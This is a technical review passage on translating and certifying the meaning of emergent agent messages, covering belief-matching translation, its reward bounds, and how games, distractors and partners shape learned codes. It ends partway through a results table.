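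A conventional translation system would choose "going" because it picks the phrase that people are most likely to use in the situations where the agent sends *f*. That probability is 0.60 for "going" and 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25 for "crossing". The slides for the talk by Andreas and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a difficult formula. One speaker answers "not sure" where a better-informed speaker answers "yes", so a system that pairs messages by situation may translate "not sure" as "yes" even though "dunno" is available.

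The KL divergence treats the two beliefs differently. It is infinite if a phrase rules out a situation that the vector leaves open, but finite if the phrase is only vaguer. For example, if the phrase leaves four equally likely situations open and the vector leaves two of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. This favours vague translations over ones that exclude the truth, which seems right for someone trying to understand an agent. But Andreas, Dragan and Klein call the criterion "rkl" in their released code. If that stands for "reverse KL", the experiments swapped the two beliefs and penalized vagueness more heavily.

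The same message can also give different beliefs in different contexts. Suppose that half the time the listener can see that the road past the intersection is empty. When it can, the speaker is equally likely to be approaching or inside before any message. In this context, *f* gives probabilities of 0.11 for approaching and 0.89 for inside, "crossing" gives 0.14 and 0.86, and "going" leaves both at 0.5. The divergences are 0.004 for "crossing" and 0.34 for "going".

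The final score averages over contexts:

q(*f*, *e*) = Σ_{x,c} p(*x*, *c* | *f*, *e*) KL(β(*f*, *c*) ‖ β(*e*, *c*))

The weight p(*x*, *c* | *f*, *e*) is proportional to p(*x*, *c*) p(*f* | *x*) p(*e* | *x*), so contexts count most when the agent would plausibly send *f* and a person would plausibly say *e*. For "crossing", the two contexts get weights of about 0.40 and 0.60, and *q* is 0.005. For "going", *q* is 0.39. The translation of *f* is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

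### Estimating the score by sampling

In a real game there are far too many situations and contexts to list, so Andreas gives a sampling procedure. For each candidate phrase, it works as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of a speaker's situation and a listener's context from the game. For each pair, draw a distractor, another situation the speaker could have been in given the same context.
2. Give each pair the weight p(*f* | *x*) p(*e* | *x*), and divide by the sum of the weights.
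3. Compute the KL divergence between the two beliefs as if the sampled situation and its distractor were the only possibilities.
4. Add up the weighted divergences.

The program does this for every phrase in its inventory and keeps the best one.

Limiting the choice to two situations makes the beliefs easy to compute, but it changes the score. In the version of the car example with a single context, half or more of the comparisons are between situations that *f* does not distinguish, or between a situation and itself. Averaged over many samples with one distractor each, the estimate for "going" would be about 0.21 instead of 0.46, and the estimate for "crossing" about 0.003 instead of 0.007. The ranking stays the same, and translation requires only the ranking. More distractors would bring the estimates closer to the exact scores.

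The procedure also needs p(*f* | *x*) for vectors. If a deterministic agent sends a slightly different vector in every situation, each vector identifies its situation exactly, and no ordinary phrase is specific enough to match it. Andreas and colleagues trained their agents with random noise added to the message, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of its 64 numbers, which makes nearby vectors interchangeable. Alongside each agent, they trained a second network to predict the agent's messages from its current observation and the message it had just received. Unlike the agent, this network has no memory of earlier steps. For people, a network of the same design predicts which phrase someone would use.

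The amount of noise affects how much a vector appears to mean. Suppose the model of the agent uses the same noise, and the listener receives exactly the typical vector for one situation. If the typical vector for another situation is 0.3 away, the message favours the first situation by only 1.6 to 1. If it is 1 away, the odds are about 260 to 1. Someone who applied the method to a system without a noisy channel would have to choose a noise level, and that choice would determine how fine a distinction counts as part of the message.

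### Belief or action

A message's meaning can be represented by what it leads a listener to believe or by what it leads the listener to do. Andreas and colleagues call the first representation semantic and the second pragmatic, and they show the difference with a small example.

One language has the words "square", "hexagon" and "circle". Another has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many", for the hexagon and the circle. The speaker sees one of the three shapes, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The square and the hexagon are large, and the circle is small.

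Translating "hexagon" into the second language then gives a different answer under each approach:

| Candidate | Listener's belief | Divergence from "hexagon" | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | hexagon or circle, equally likely | 0.69 | could be either |
| "few" | square | infinite | large, which is correct |

Matching messages by belief selects "many", which is true but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. Matching them by action instead selects "few", which leads the listener to pull the right lever and convinces them that the speaker saw a square.

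Andreas and colleagues matched messages by belief because they wanted to help people understand agents, and a translation like "few" would give people false beliefs about what an agent had seen. They write that matching actions would be natural if the aim were only to let people and agents work together. This distinction seems right, though someone who wants to predict what the *receiving* agent will do has a reason to care about actions too.

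In a reference game the difference mostly disappears, because the listener acts by picking out the target, which reveals what it believes. In the lever game the difference remains, because two different shapes call for the same lever.

A bigger difference is that β describes an ideal listener's belief. Its formula uses the speaker's habits and the prior, but nothing about the actual receiver. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents generally don't compute this belief explicitly, but they cite earlier work in which both behaved roughly as if they did.

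The assumption can fail badly. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses an action and a payoff table, redrawn every round, sets the rewards for each pair of actions. The agents could send each other messages before acting. These messages gave information about the sender's next action, and in one plot an agent appeared to announce its plans. But in 89 to 99.9 per cent of test games, depending on the size of the table, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did.

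Each agent's messages were just as informative about its own actions when Lowe and colleagues delivered random messages in their place, so this link had not developed to help the receiver. They traced it to layers that each agent used both to choose actions and to produce messages. When each agent used separate networks for the two tasks, the link nearly vanished.

A belief-based translator would translate such a message as something like "I will take the first action". This accurately describes what someone could learn from the message but is misleading about what the message does. Denotation tables avoid this error because they come from the decoder, so if the decoder ignored its messages, every vector would have the same table.

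### How much reward a translation can cost

Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a listener can lose by relying on a translator that ignores actions. The proof covers a simplified game in which the speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. It assumes the listener is rational, meaning it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief.

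Their first proposition compares a listener who understands the agent's vectors with one who hears translations. If *q* is at most *D* (here a number, not the decoder) for every translation, the second listener's expected reward is at most √(2*D*) lower than the first's.

The proof starts with a single context. Let *u* be the best action given the belief from *f*, and *u*′ the best action given the belief from the phrase *e*. Let δ be the total variation distance between the beliefs, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For any reward between 0 and 1, the expected values under the two beliefs differ by at most δ. Writing E_f and E_e for those expected values,

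E_f[*r*(*u*)] ≤ E_e[*r*(*u*)] + δ ≤ E_e[*r*(*u*′)] + δ ≤ E_f[*r*(*u*′)] + 2δ

The first and last steps switch between beliefs, and each adds at most δ to the loss. The middle step holds because *u*′ is the best action under the belief from *e*. So a listener who acts on the translation loses at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality gives δ ≤ √(KL/2), so the loss is at most √(2 KL). By Jensen's inequality, the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the average loss over contexts is at most √(2*D*), provided that *D* is an upper bound on the average divergence over those same contexts.

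That condition exposes a gap in the published proof. The score *q* is an average that gives most weight to contexts where both *f* and *e* are likely, but the listener hears the translation whenever the agent sends *f*. The proof therefore uses *q* to bound a loss calculated with different weights.

An example shows that the gap matters. Suppose there are two road layouts, equally common and known to both players, and the speaker is moving half the time. The agent sends *f* whenever it is moving. On the first layout, people say "go" exactly when they are moving. On the second, they say it once in 1,000 times when moving and once in 100 when waiting. A speaker who says "go" on the second layout is therefore 10 times as likely to be waiting as moving, and the divergence there is ln 11, or 2.4. But that layout gets only about 0.1 per cent of the weight in *q*, because people so rarely say "go"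 while moving there. The score is 0.0024, so the loss should be no more than 0.07. Yet a listener rewarded for guessing whether the speaker is moving would be wrong every time *f* is translated as "go" on the second layout. The listener would lose half the reward for this message, and a quarter of the reward overall if the translator handles the agent's other message perfectly.

The guarantee does hold if *D* limits the average divergence over all contexts in which the agent sends *f*, whatever people would say in those contexts. The original weights also suffice if the context reveals nothing about the speaker's situation. In a reference game, where both players see the same candidates, the context does reveal something about it.

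Even the corrected guarantee quickly becomes weak:

| *D* | Largest possible loss, √(2*D*) |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 | 1.18 |

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proposition guarantees nothing when *D* is 0.5 or more. If the listener who understands the vectors earns only 0.8 on average, the guarantee disappears once *D* reaches 0.32. In the hexagon example, the best translation has a *D* of 0.69, so the proposition doesn't guarantee the listener any reward.

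Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit. In the single-context car example, suppose that waiting earns 0.5, and driving on earns 1 if the intersection is free and 0 otherwise. After *f*, the listener should wait. After "crossing", it also waits, so it loses nothing, against a limit of 0.12. After "going", it thinks the intersection is probably free and drives on, which earns 0.2 on average, a loss of 0.3 against a limit of 0.96.

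Andreas and colleagues fairly describe the result as a source of intuition about idealized games. The guarantee does not cover their driving game, because it lasts many steps and has rewards above 1, and they do not report values of *q* for their experiments.

### People who play in different ways

The second proposition covers human players who use different strategies. Some drivers might report their position on the map, and others their position relative to the intersection. If an agent's code resembles only one of these strategies, the translator should find that strategy, even if few people use it.

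The proposition assumes that no phrase belongs to more than one strategy. If the phrases of one strategy match the agent's vectors with *q* = 0, and all other phrases have *q* above 0, then every vector gets a translation from the matching strategy. Read literally, the published condition requires every phrase of that strategy to match every vector, which would make all the vectors mean the same thing. The sensible reading is that each vector exactly matches at least one phrase in the strategy.

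The result follows from choosing the phrase with the lowest score. It is useful because the score does not penalize rare phrases. Suppose only 5 per cent of drivers use the agent's strategy. Each of their phrases is then 5 per cent as probable as it would be if all drivers used that strategy. This factor is the same in every situation, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves the listener's belief unchanged. The conventional criterion would usually pick a phrase used by the other 95 per cent.

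Disjointness matters because a shared phrase would blend two meanings. If some drivers say "left" to announce a turn and others to report which side of the map they are on, the belief a listener forms after "left" mixes the two and may match neither. Andreas and colleagues mention that strategies can share phrases as long as they never use the same phrase in the same situation, but the recovered strategy can then be a mixture of human ones that varies with the situation. With messages of one to three words, some overlap between drivers seems hard to avoid.

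### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two reference games and the driving game. In the first reference game, both players see two colours, and the speaker must communicate which is the target. The human messages come from a large dataset of colour names, and the inventory contains every individual word that occurs at least five times. The second game uses pairs of bird photographs, and its inventory contains the 50 most frequent two-word sequences from written descriptions.

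No suitable data existed for the driving game, so the researchers recruited pairs of people on Mechanical Turk, told them they were driving in thick fog with another car nearby, and let them exchange messages of one to three words. They collected 382 games with more than 2,000 messages on five road layouts, and kept 100 games for testing. The inventory consists of every message that people sent more than three times.

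In the main test, a listener sees a translated message and two situations and guesses which one the speaker was in, so chance accuracy is 0.50. The agent guesses when the message comes from a person. For messages from the agent to people, the researchers used a simulated human, a simple model that scores how well the words of a message fit a situation. This model made the same choice as real people 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for both birds and driving.

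They compared belief matching with random translation and with the conventional criterion, which picks the phrase that most often accompanies the message:

| Game | Translation | Agent to simulated human | Human to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Conventional | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| | Belief | **0.86** | **0.73** |
| | *None (shared language)* | *0.83* | *1.00* |
| Birds | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
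| | Conventional | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Belief | **0.75** | **0.60** |
| | *None (shared language)* | *0.77* | *0.95* |
| Driving | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Conventional | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | Belief | **0.57** | **0.61** |
| | *None (shared language)* | *0.77* | *0.85* |

In the rows without translation, the speaker and listener use the same language. People's messages go to the simulated human, and the agent's vectors go to another copy of the agent.

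Belief matching scores higher than the conventional criterion in all six comparisons. The first column of scores matters most for interpretation, and there the gain is 12 to 18 percentage points. In the reference games, the simulated human does about as well with translated vectors as with messages from people. Translating people's words into vectors works much less well, with gains of only 3 and 5 points in the reference games and scores far below what agents achieve with each other. One likely reason is that people's words carry less information than the vectors, and translation cannot add the missing information.

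For colours, the translated vectors score slightly higher than people's own words, 0.86 against 0.83. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent found a better strategy than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserved it. That is possible, but a test on a simulated human cannot confirm it. If the simulated human also disagrees with real people on 17 per cent of translated colours, real people could score anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on which cases they disagree about. For driving, the same calculation gives a range of 0.34 to 0.80 around the score of 0.57, so the experiment does not show that a real driver would do better than chance. Testing the translations directly on people would have resolved both questions.

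The translations look sensible. For one pair of birds, the best phrases were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". One colour vector was translated as "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". In the driving game, one agent's message was translated as "at goal", "done" and "left to top". The phrases in a list are not always synonyms. For example, "at goal" and "done" are much closer in meaning to each other than to "left to top".

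A separate test in the driving game measured whether translation helps the players cooperate. The researchers replayed the actions and messages of a recorded human driver, who therefore could not react to anything, and let the agent drive the other car with translations of the human's messages:

| Players | Translation | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and recorded human | Random | 1.35 | 0.64 |
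| | Conventional | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| | Belief | **1.54** | 0.67 |
| Two agents | None | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people | None | not reported | 0.77 |

Belief matching scores slightly higher than the conventional criterion and completes the same share of games. With 100 test games, its 3-point advantage over random translation is about three games, which could easily be chance. The comparison with two agents is also not quite fair, because two agents can respond to each other, so even a perfect translation of the human's messages might not have reached 1.93. The test also provides little evidence about interpretation, because it doesn't use the agent's own messages.

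### What the method needs to know

Computing a belief requires the prior p(*x*, *c*), or at least a way to sample from it. Either is easy to get for a game that runs on a computer. Outside such games, somebody has to decide which situations are common, and that choice can affect the translation. For example, a phrase that misleads only in rare situations will score well until those situations become frequent.

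Matching messages also requires a model of how each side produces them. Modeling the agent takes only compute, since it can play as many games as necessary, but modeling people requires records of what they said and the situations they were in. If most situations occur only once in the records, as could easily happen in the driving game, the model has to generalize from similar ones, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the beliefs calculated from it.

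Researchers disagree about whether this method uses parallel data, the matched pairs of sentences that ordinary translation systems learn from. Andreas and colleagues write that they have none, because a person and an agent in the same situation may send messages with different functions. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, count the method among those that "crucially used parallel" pairs. Both descriptions are defensible, since the belief criterion never assumes that two messages from the same situation mean the same thing, but anyone with the human records and the agent could pair messages by running the agent in the recorded situations. Andreas and colleagues did this to build their conventional baseline.

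Levy and colleagues did without the pairs by training a translation system on two separate collections, messages that agents had exchanged about photographs and English captions. The translations usually captured the main objects in a photograph but missed finer details. Their average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference captions on a scale from 0 to 100, was between 6 and 9, depending on the game. Translation is therefore possible without records that link phrases to situations, but the system then has no direct check that a message and its translation give a listener the same belief.

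The last requirement is a fixed inventory of phrases. The program scores every phrase and returns the best one, even when none comes close to expressing the message. If an agent told birds apart by the length of their beaks and none of the 50 phrases mentioned beaks, the translation might still be "large bird". A high value of *q* would indicate a poor match, so a translation is more informative when reported with its score. The program also cannot combine phrases into longer descriptions, unlike translators that compose new ones, such as the one in UniReps' *Neural Babel*.

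## How the choice of game limits what can be certified

The phrases in an inventory usually come from people who played the agents' game or described the same sort of objects, so the game limits which descriptions can be candidates. It also determines which worlds a researcher can sample for the denotation tables and which distinctions between objects earned the agents reward. A certificate that a vector means "red" is a claim about a particular vector, decoder and game, and it can fail in another game even if neither network changes.

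What can be certified also depends on what the speaker sees. Andreas and Klein's encoder sees every object that the decoder will judge, so it can fit its message to the scene. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) contrasts this with games in which the speaker sees only the target. In those games, the message has to distinguish the target from the whole distribution of distractors (non-target objects) that the game could draw.

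### One target or several

Suppose a game has exactly one target per scene, and the encoder sends the same vector *f* whenever the target is a blue circle. Does *f* mean "blue" or "blue circle"?

| Scene | Targets | Other objects | "blue" | "blue circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue circle | red circle, green square | correct | correct |
| B | blue circle | blue square, red circle | wrongly adds the square | correct |
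| C | blue circle, blue square | red circle | correct | misses the square |

If every training scene is like A, both readings earn full reward, so training cannot separate them. Scenes like B favour "blue circle". Only scenes like C would favour "blue", and they have two targets, so this game cannot include them. A tester can still give the decoder *f* together with a blue square, but if every training scene was like A, its answer shows only how the network extrapolates.

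Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, make the same point about games with a single target. They add that agents in such games cannot meaningfully express "red or blue", because it makes sense only for several objects. Andreas and Klein's game avoids both problems because any selection of objects can be the targets.

### The same concepts in three games

To find out how much this matters, Mu and Goodman trained pairs of networks, a "teacher" and a "student", on three games. In the reference game, all the targets are copies of one picture, such as a particular red triangle. In the set reference game, the targets are different pictures that fit one concept, such as several red triangles. In the concept game, the targets also fit one concept, but the teacher and the student see different pictures. The student judges each picture separately, like Andreas and Klein's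 decoder, but the messages are short strings of symbols instead of vectors.

One set of pictures, ShapeWorld, shows five computer-drawn shapes in six colours. The reference game uses the 30 combinations of shape and colour. The other two games use 312 concepts, including single attributes, negations, and pairs joined by "and" or "or". The other set contains bird photographs, with species as the concepts.

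The researchers had to choose distractors carefully, because if a game about "grey and not circle" contains no grey circles, "grey" works just as well. For concepts with "and", they made a third of the distractors fail only one condition, a third fail only the other, and a third fail both. Even so, agents in the two set games easily got stuck at about 83 per cent accuracy by using colour and ignoring shape, and the researchers had to add randomness to the teacher's choice of symbols. Judged by score alone, those agents might have seemed fairly good at communicating "red triangle", even though their messages meant something closer to "red".

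The results were:

| Pictures | Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts (%) | Accuracy, new concepts (%) | Message entropy | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld | Reference | **97** | **98** | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| | Set reference | 92 | 87 | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| | Concept | 88 | 75 | **2.4** | **0.66** |
| Birds | Reference | **93** | **89** | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| | Set reference | 89 | 78 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
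| | Concept | 88 | 73 | **4.1** | **0.26** |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Message entropy measures how much the teacher's messages vary for a single concept, and is 0 if the teacher always sends the same one. Adjusted mutual information measures how closely messages and concepts correspond, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The agents with the highest accuracy therefore sent messages that were almost unrelated to the concepts. The ShapeWorld games have different numbers of concepts, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the researchers also tested each pair of agents on the games it had not trained on. On the reference game, the messages had an adjusted mutual information of 0.04 for agents trained on that game, 0.43 for agents trained on the set reference game, and 0.60 for agents trained on the concept game, so the difference comes from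 the training.

The accuracy scores for ShapeWorld show the same thing from the student's side:

| Tested on | Trained on reference (%) | Trained on set reference (%) | Trained on concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98 | 91 | 83 |
| Set reference | 56 | 90 | 83 |
| Concept | 50 | 90 | 82 |

The agents from the reference game were tested only on the 30 combinations they could have met in their own game, yet they did no better than chance when teacher and student saw different pictures. "Red triangle" would therefore be a wrong interpretation of their messages, even though it describes the target in every scene that produced them. On birds, these agents did slightly better, scoring 64 per cent on the set reference game and 56 per cent on the concept game.

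Increasing the number of targets also made messages more regular, in that similar concepts were more likely to get similar messages. Mu and Goodman found this in both set games and on both kinds of picture, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.90. A few pictures may share an incidental visual feature that the teacher can exploit, but a large and varied set is less likely to have anything in common except the concept. Giving teacher and student different pictures of a single target, which other researchers had recommended, made messages more regular for birds but not for ShapeWorld.

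The set games still did not produce a perfect code. A student that received the true formula for each ShapeWorld concept was right 99.8 per cent of the time, well above the agents' best score in those games.

### Building a message from its parts

Another advantage of the set games is that the teacher produces messages for "red" and for "triangle" as well as for "red triangle", so one can check whether the message for the combination can be derived from the messages for its parts.

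A general way to measure this comes from Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. His tree reconstruction error measures how well a simple rule can rebuild a set of messages from basic pieces. The researcher writes each input *x* as a tree *d*, such as (red, square), and chooses a distance δ and an operation ∗ that combines two messages. Each basic attribute gets an unknown message η, and applying ∗ up the tree gives a prediction f̂_η(*d*). The researcher then looks for the pieces that fit best:

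η\* = argmin_η Σ δ(*f*(*x*), f̂_η(*d*))

The error is the average distance that remains. As a small example, let each message be one number and let ∗ be addition:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 |
| Blue | 4 | 6 |

Setting red to 1, blue to 2, circle to 2 and square to 4 reproduces all four messages, so the error is 0. If the message for the blue square were 8 instead of 6, no choice of pieces would reproduce all four messages, and the smallest possible total error would be 2, or 0.5 per message.

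The result depends on how freely the researcher can choose the operation. Andreas points out that if every input has its own tree, some operation always gives an error of 0, because it can list the right answer for each combination. This is an extreme version of the worry that Andreas and Klein's matrices might have memorized their training pairs.

A code can also have a low error and still work poorly. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents to communicate about two objects at a time. Codes with a lower error lost less reward on new combinations (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (0.57). Many of the low-error codes were trivial. A speaker that always sends the same message, for instance, has a low error because its code is very regular.

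Mu and Goodman adapted this idea to their discrete messages. They did not need to infer the pieces, since they had real messages for "red" and "triangle", so they learned the operations instead:

1. They collected 200,000 messages from a trained teacher.
2. For each of the 11 colours and shapes, they trained a small language model to produce messages like the teacher's.
3. They trained a network for NOT, which turns a message for "red" into one for "not red".
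4. They trained networks for AND and OR, which take the messages for two parts and produce one for the combination.
5. They built messages for combinations that these networks had never seen and gave them to the student.

To guard against memorization in this last step, the researchers set aside a fifth of the combinations with "and" and "or", half of them to decide when to stop training and half for the final test. They compared the student's accuracy with what it achieved on three other kinds of message:

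| Message for a new combination | Set reference (%) | Concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 86 | 84 |
| Built from the parts | **65** | **70** |
| The teacher's, for the most similar concept | 56 | 56 |
| The teacher's, for a random concept | 50 | 50 |

The built messages scored higher than messages for the most similar concept, so AND and OR have some regular counterpart in the code. They covered about 30 per cent of the distance from that baseline to the teacher's own messages in the set reference game, and 50 per cent in the concept game. On combinations used in training, the built messages scored 81 and 82 per cent. Their drop on unseen combinations is much larger than the teacher's, which suggests that the networks had partly memorized the training combinations.

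The shortfall on new combinations could mean that the networks missed a rule or that the code has no consistent rule. Mu and Goodman leave both possibilities open, but individual messages suggest that the code is at least partly irregular. One teacher's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

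The test cannot show whether NOT generalizes, because 11 negations are too few. As a check, the researchers trained the network on the true formulas, where the rule is to remove the "not". It still memorized the examples and failed on a new one. Andreas and Klein's linear operators captured negation better than any other operation, so the two studies cannot confirm each other on that point.

### When "dog" is the wrong kind of description

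In the two-picture game whose agents could also communicate about random noise, a noun like "dog" is the wrong kind of description. The sender might use a symbol for whichever picture has the higher value on some feature, where a dog has the value 0.6, a chair 0.2 and a telephone 0.9. If the dog is paired with the chair, the symbol picks out the dog, and a researcher may write down "dog". If the dog is paired with the telephone, the same symbol picks out the telephone. The receiver also picks one picture when given two dogs or two patches of noise, although "dog" describes both of the dogs and neither of the patches.

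A correct description would be a comparison, such as "the one with more of this feature". If the inventory contains only nouns, the best match may still be "dog", and it may fit rather well in a game where dogs often have high values of that feature.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar each network's internal vectors were for every pair of photographs, then compared these similarities across networks. In successful senders and receivers, the similarities were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98. Their correlation with the similarities between the input image features was only 0.33. In the few sender-receiver pairs that failed to learn the game, the sender's correlation with the input was higher, at 0.58. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, similarity rose from 0.02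 to 0.94.

One remedy was to show the sender and the receiver different photographs of the same two concepts, so that they could not rely on details of a particular picture, but this was not enough. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, and the best pair of agents scored 83 per cent on the game it was trained on and 87 per cent on noise.

However, the agents' input was 4,096 numbers from a late layer of an image classifier. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies with such fixed features show how a code relates to the input, not to the agents' own visual perception. Agents that learned to see for themselves might rely on other features, so the finding may not apply to them.

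Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) explain why the game allows such codes in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. A sender might have two symbols for four equally common pictures, with the values 1, 2, 9 and 10 on some scale. The receiver chooses between the target and one randomly drawn distractor, and has to guess when both have the same symbol. If each symbol covers two pictures, this happens half the time, so accuracy is 75 per cent whether the sender groups 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, or 1 with 9 and 2 with 10.

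The grouping does matter if the receiver has to reproduce the target's value. The average squared error is then 0.25 for the sensible grouping and 16 for the other. Ben Zion and colleagues prove more generally that when the game draws distractors independently and the receiver can be any function, the best achievable score in the choosing game depends only on how often the sender uses each message, so even a random assignment of messages can be optimal. They also prove that every optimal code for the reproducing game groups similar inputs.

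Trained networks grouped inputs less arbitrarily than the proof allows. In the choosing game, inputs that shared a message varied 18 per cent less than in a random grouping for one set of pictures, and 31 per cent less for another. In the reproducing game, they varied 48 and 64 per cent less. A description can therefore fit a code from a choosing game, but the game doesn't guarantee that one will.

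### What a change of distractors does

Changing the distractors in training can change the messages, but changing them only in a test does not. In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) gave the same listener the same messages with 100 candidate pictures. The listener found the target 96.6 per cent of the time when the distractors were random and 63.8 per cent when they resembled the target. Results from denotation tables likewise depend on the choice of worlds, because a description can match a vector closely in worlds full of easy objects and poorly in worlds full of borderline ones.

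Changing the distractors used in training changes the code that agents develop. Levy and colleagues trained agents on one collection of photographs with four ways of choosing the nine distractors. If the target was a giraffe, for example, the distractors might be random pictures, things from other categories, other animals, or other giraffes. Agents that had to tell animals apart used 73 per cent of the available symbols, while those that had to tell giraffes apart used 56 per cent. English translations had the highest BLEU score, 9.2, for agents whose distractors came from other categories, and the lowest, 6.1, for agents that had to tell animals apart.

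The researchers suspect that agents in the giraffe game relied on things like camera angle, background and object size. They did not test this, but it would make sense, since "giraffe" describes all ten candidates and so cannot help the receiver choose.

Even repeating the same training can produce a different code. When Levy and colleagues ran one game several times from different random starting weights, the pictures whose messages translated well differed from run to run.

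### New partners

If two codes differ only in their labels, so that symbol 1 in one is used as symbol 3 is in the other, a researcher can transfer a certificate between them by relabelling the symbols. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested whether relabelling was enough in a simulated task where a flying observer sees which of four sectors contains the goal and sends one of four symbols to a vehicle on the ground. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers mixed observers and vehicles from 25 separate training runs, success fell to 14 per cent, and the best relabelling they could find left at least 77 per cent of that gap in place.

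The symbols carried about as much information about the direction the vehicle had to steer as about the four sectors, which may help explain why relabelling did so little. A certificate for one pair would therefore be of little use for another, even though both had learned the same task.

A signal can also mean different things to the two agents that use it. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied a game in which the sender sees a red or green light and the receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. Neither sees what the other sees or does, and they take turns in the two roles. Suppose that red calls for "open" and green for "close". The following habits always succeed:

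| Agent | Sends on red | Sends on green | On hearing A | On hearing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | closes | opens |
| 2 | B | A | opens | closes |

Agent 1 sends A to get the switch opened, but closes the switch when it receives A. In the experiment, pairs reached full reward in every run, yet in about half of all rounds the sender would have responded to the same signal by doing the opposite of what the receiver did.

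The problem appears when a third agent joins, because the signal A means "open" when agent 1 sends it and "close" when agent 2 sends it. After the third agent joined, the groups averaged only 80 per cent of the maximum reward. When three agents all played with each other from the start, sender and receiver interpreted the signal the same way 98 per cent of the time, and a fourth agent could join with almost no lasting loss.

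Andreas and Klein's encoder never acts as a listener, so this confusion cannot arise there. In systems where agents both send and receive, each receiver needs its own denotation table. Training in larger groups may make the tables more alike. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), which studies agents that communicate by sketching, reports that agents from larger populations are easier for unfamiliar groups to understand.

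### When a new certificate is necessary

Whether an old certificate survives depends on what has changed:

| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Another decoder reads the messages | what the vectors do with the old decoder | every table, with the new decoder |
| Another encoder sends messages to the old decoder | what each tested vector picks out | which vectors the new encoder sends, and any that are new |
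| New kinds of object | decisions about the old kinds | decisions about the new kinds |
| The same kinds of object in other proportions | exact matches that cover every kind | agreement scores |
| More training, with any change of targets, distractors or partners | nothing for certain | every table |

The rows about objects assume a decoder that classifies each object separately. If the decoder takes the whole scene as input, a new combination of familiar objects can also change how it classifies them.

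A change in the proportions of objects in the collection is easy to overlook because both networks stay the same. Suppose that a vector behaves like "orange and arch" but is certified as "orange". If orange objects that are not arches make up 2 per cent of the collection, agreement on single objects is 98 per cent. In a new collection where they make up 30 per cent, agreement falls to 70 per cent. Anyone who publishes a certificate should therefore give the agreement for each kind of object it covers, so that others can work out the agreement for their own collection.

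## Descriptions written by a trained translator

Researchers can train a network to take the vector as input and generate a description, instead of searching an inventory of phrases. This translator can combine words in new ways, but it produces a description for every vector, even when that description is wrong, so researchers still need to test its output.

### Neural Babel

*Neural Babel* (UniReps) trained a translator of this kind for a game modelled on Andreas and Klein's. Each object has a colour, a shape and an outline thickness, with nine possible features across the three properties. The reported figures are consistent with three values for each property, which would give 27 kinds of object and 80,730 possible worlds containing five objects of different kinds. The targets in each world follow one of 72 rules: nine single features such as "red", nine negations, and 54 pairs such as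 "red and circle" or "triangle or thick".

The speaker sees the objects and the targets, but not the rule, and sends a vector of 12 numbers. The listener judges one object at a time. The pair were 99.56 per cent accurate on new examples.

UniReps then checked whether vectors for the same rule resembled each other, using 100 vectors for each of nine rules. The table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, with its standard deviation:

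| Vectors | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| As sent | 0.908 ± 0.090 | 0.865 ± 0.097 |
| After subtracting the average vector | 0.246 ± 0.519 | −0.069 ± 0.500 |

The vectors shared a large constant part, which made any two of them look alike. Subtracting their average widened the gap between the two columns from 0.04 to 0.32. But the spread grew by almost the same factor, so in standard deviations the gap rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6.

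UniReps took the remaining variation as a sign that the vectors also contain other information, perhaps about the particular world. The variation could also arise because several rules often fit the same five objects, and the speaker is not given the one the researchers used. When they chose the targets with the rule "red", the speaker may have sent a vector that means "red or circle".

The translator is a network with five layers. It reads the vector, minus the average, and writes three tokens, each from a vocabulary of 13: the nine features, "and", "or", "not" and a blank. UniReps trained it on 1,364,666 pairs of vectors and rules, and tested it on others:

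| Correct if the output | All outputs (%) | Well-formed outputs only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| is the exact rule | 38.17 | not reported |
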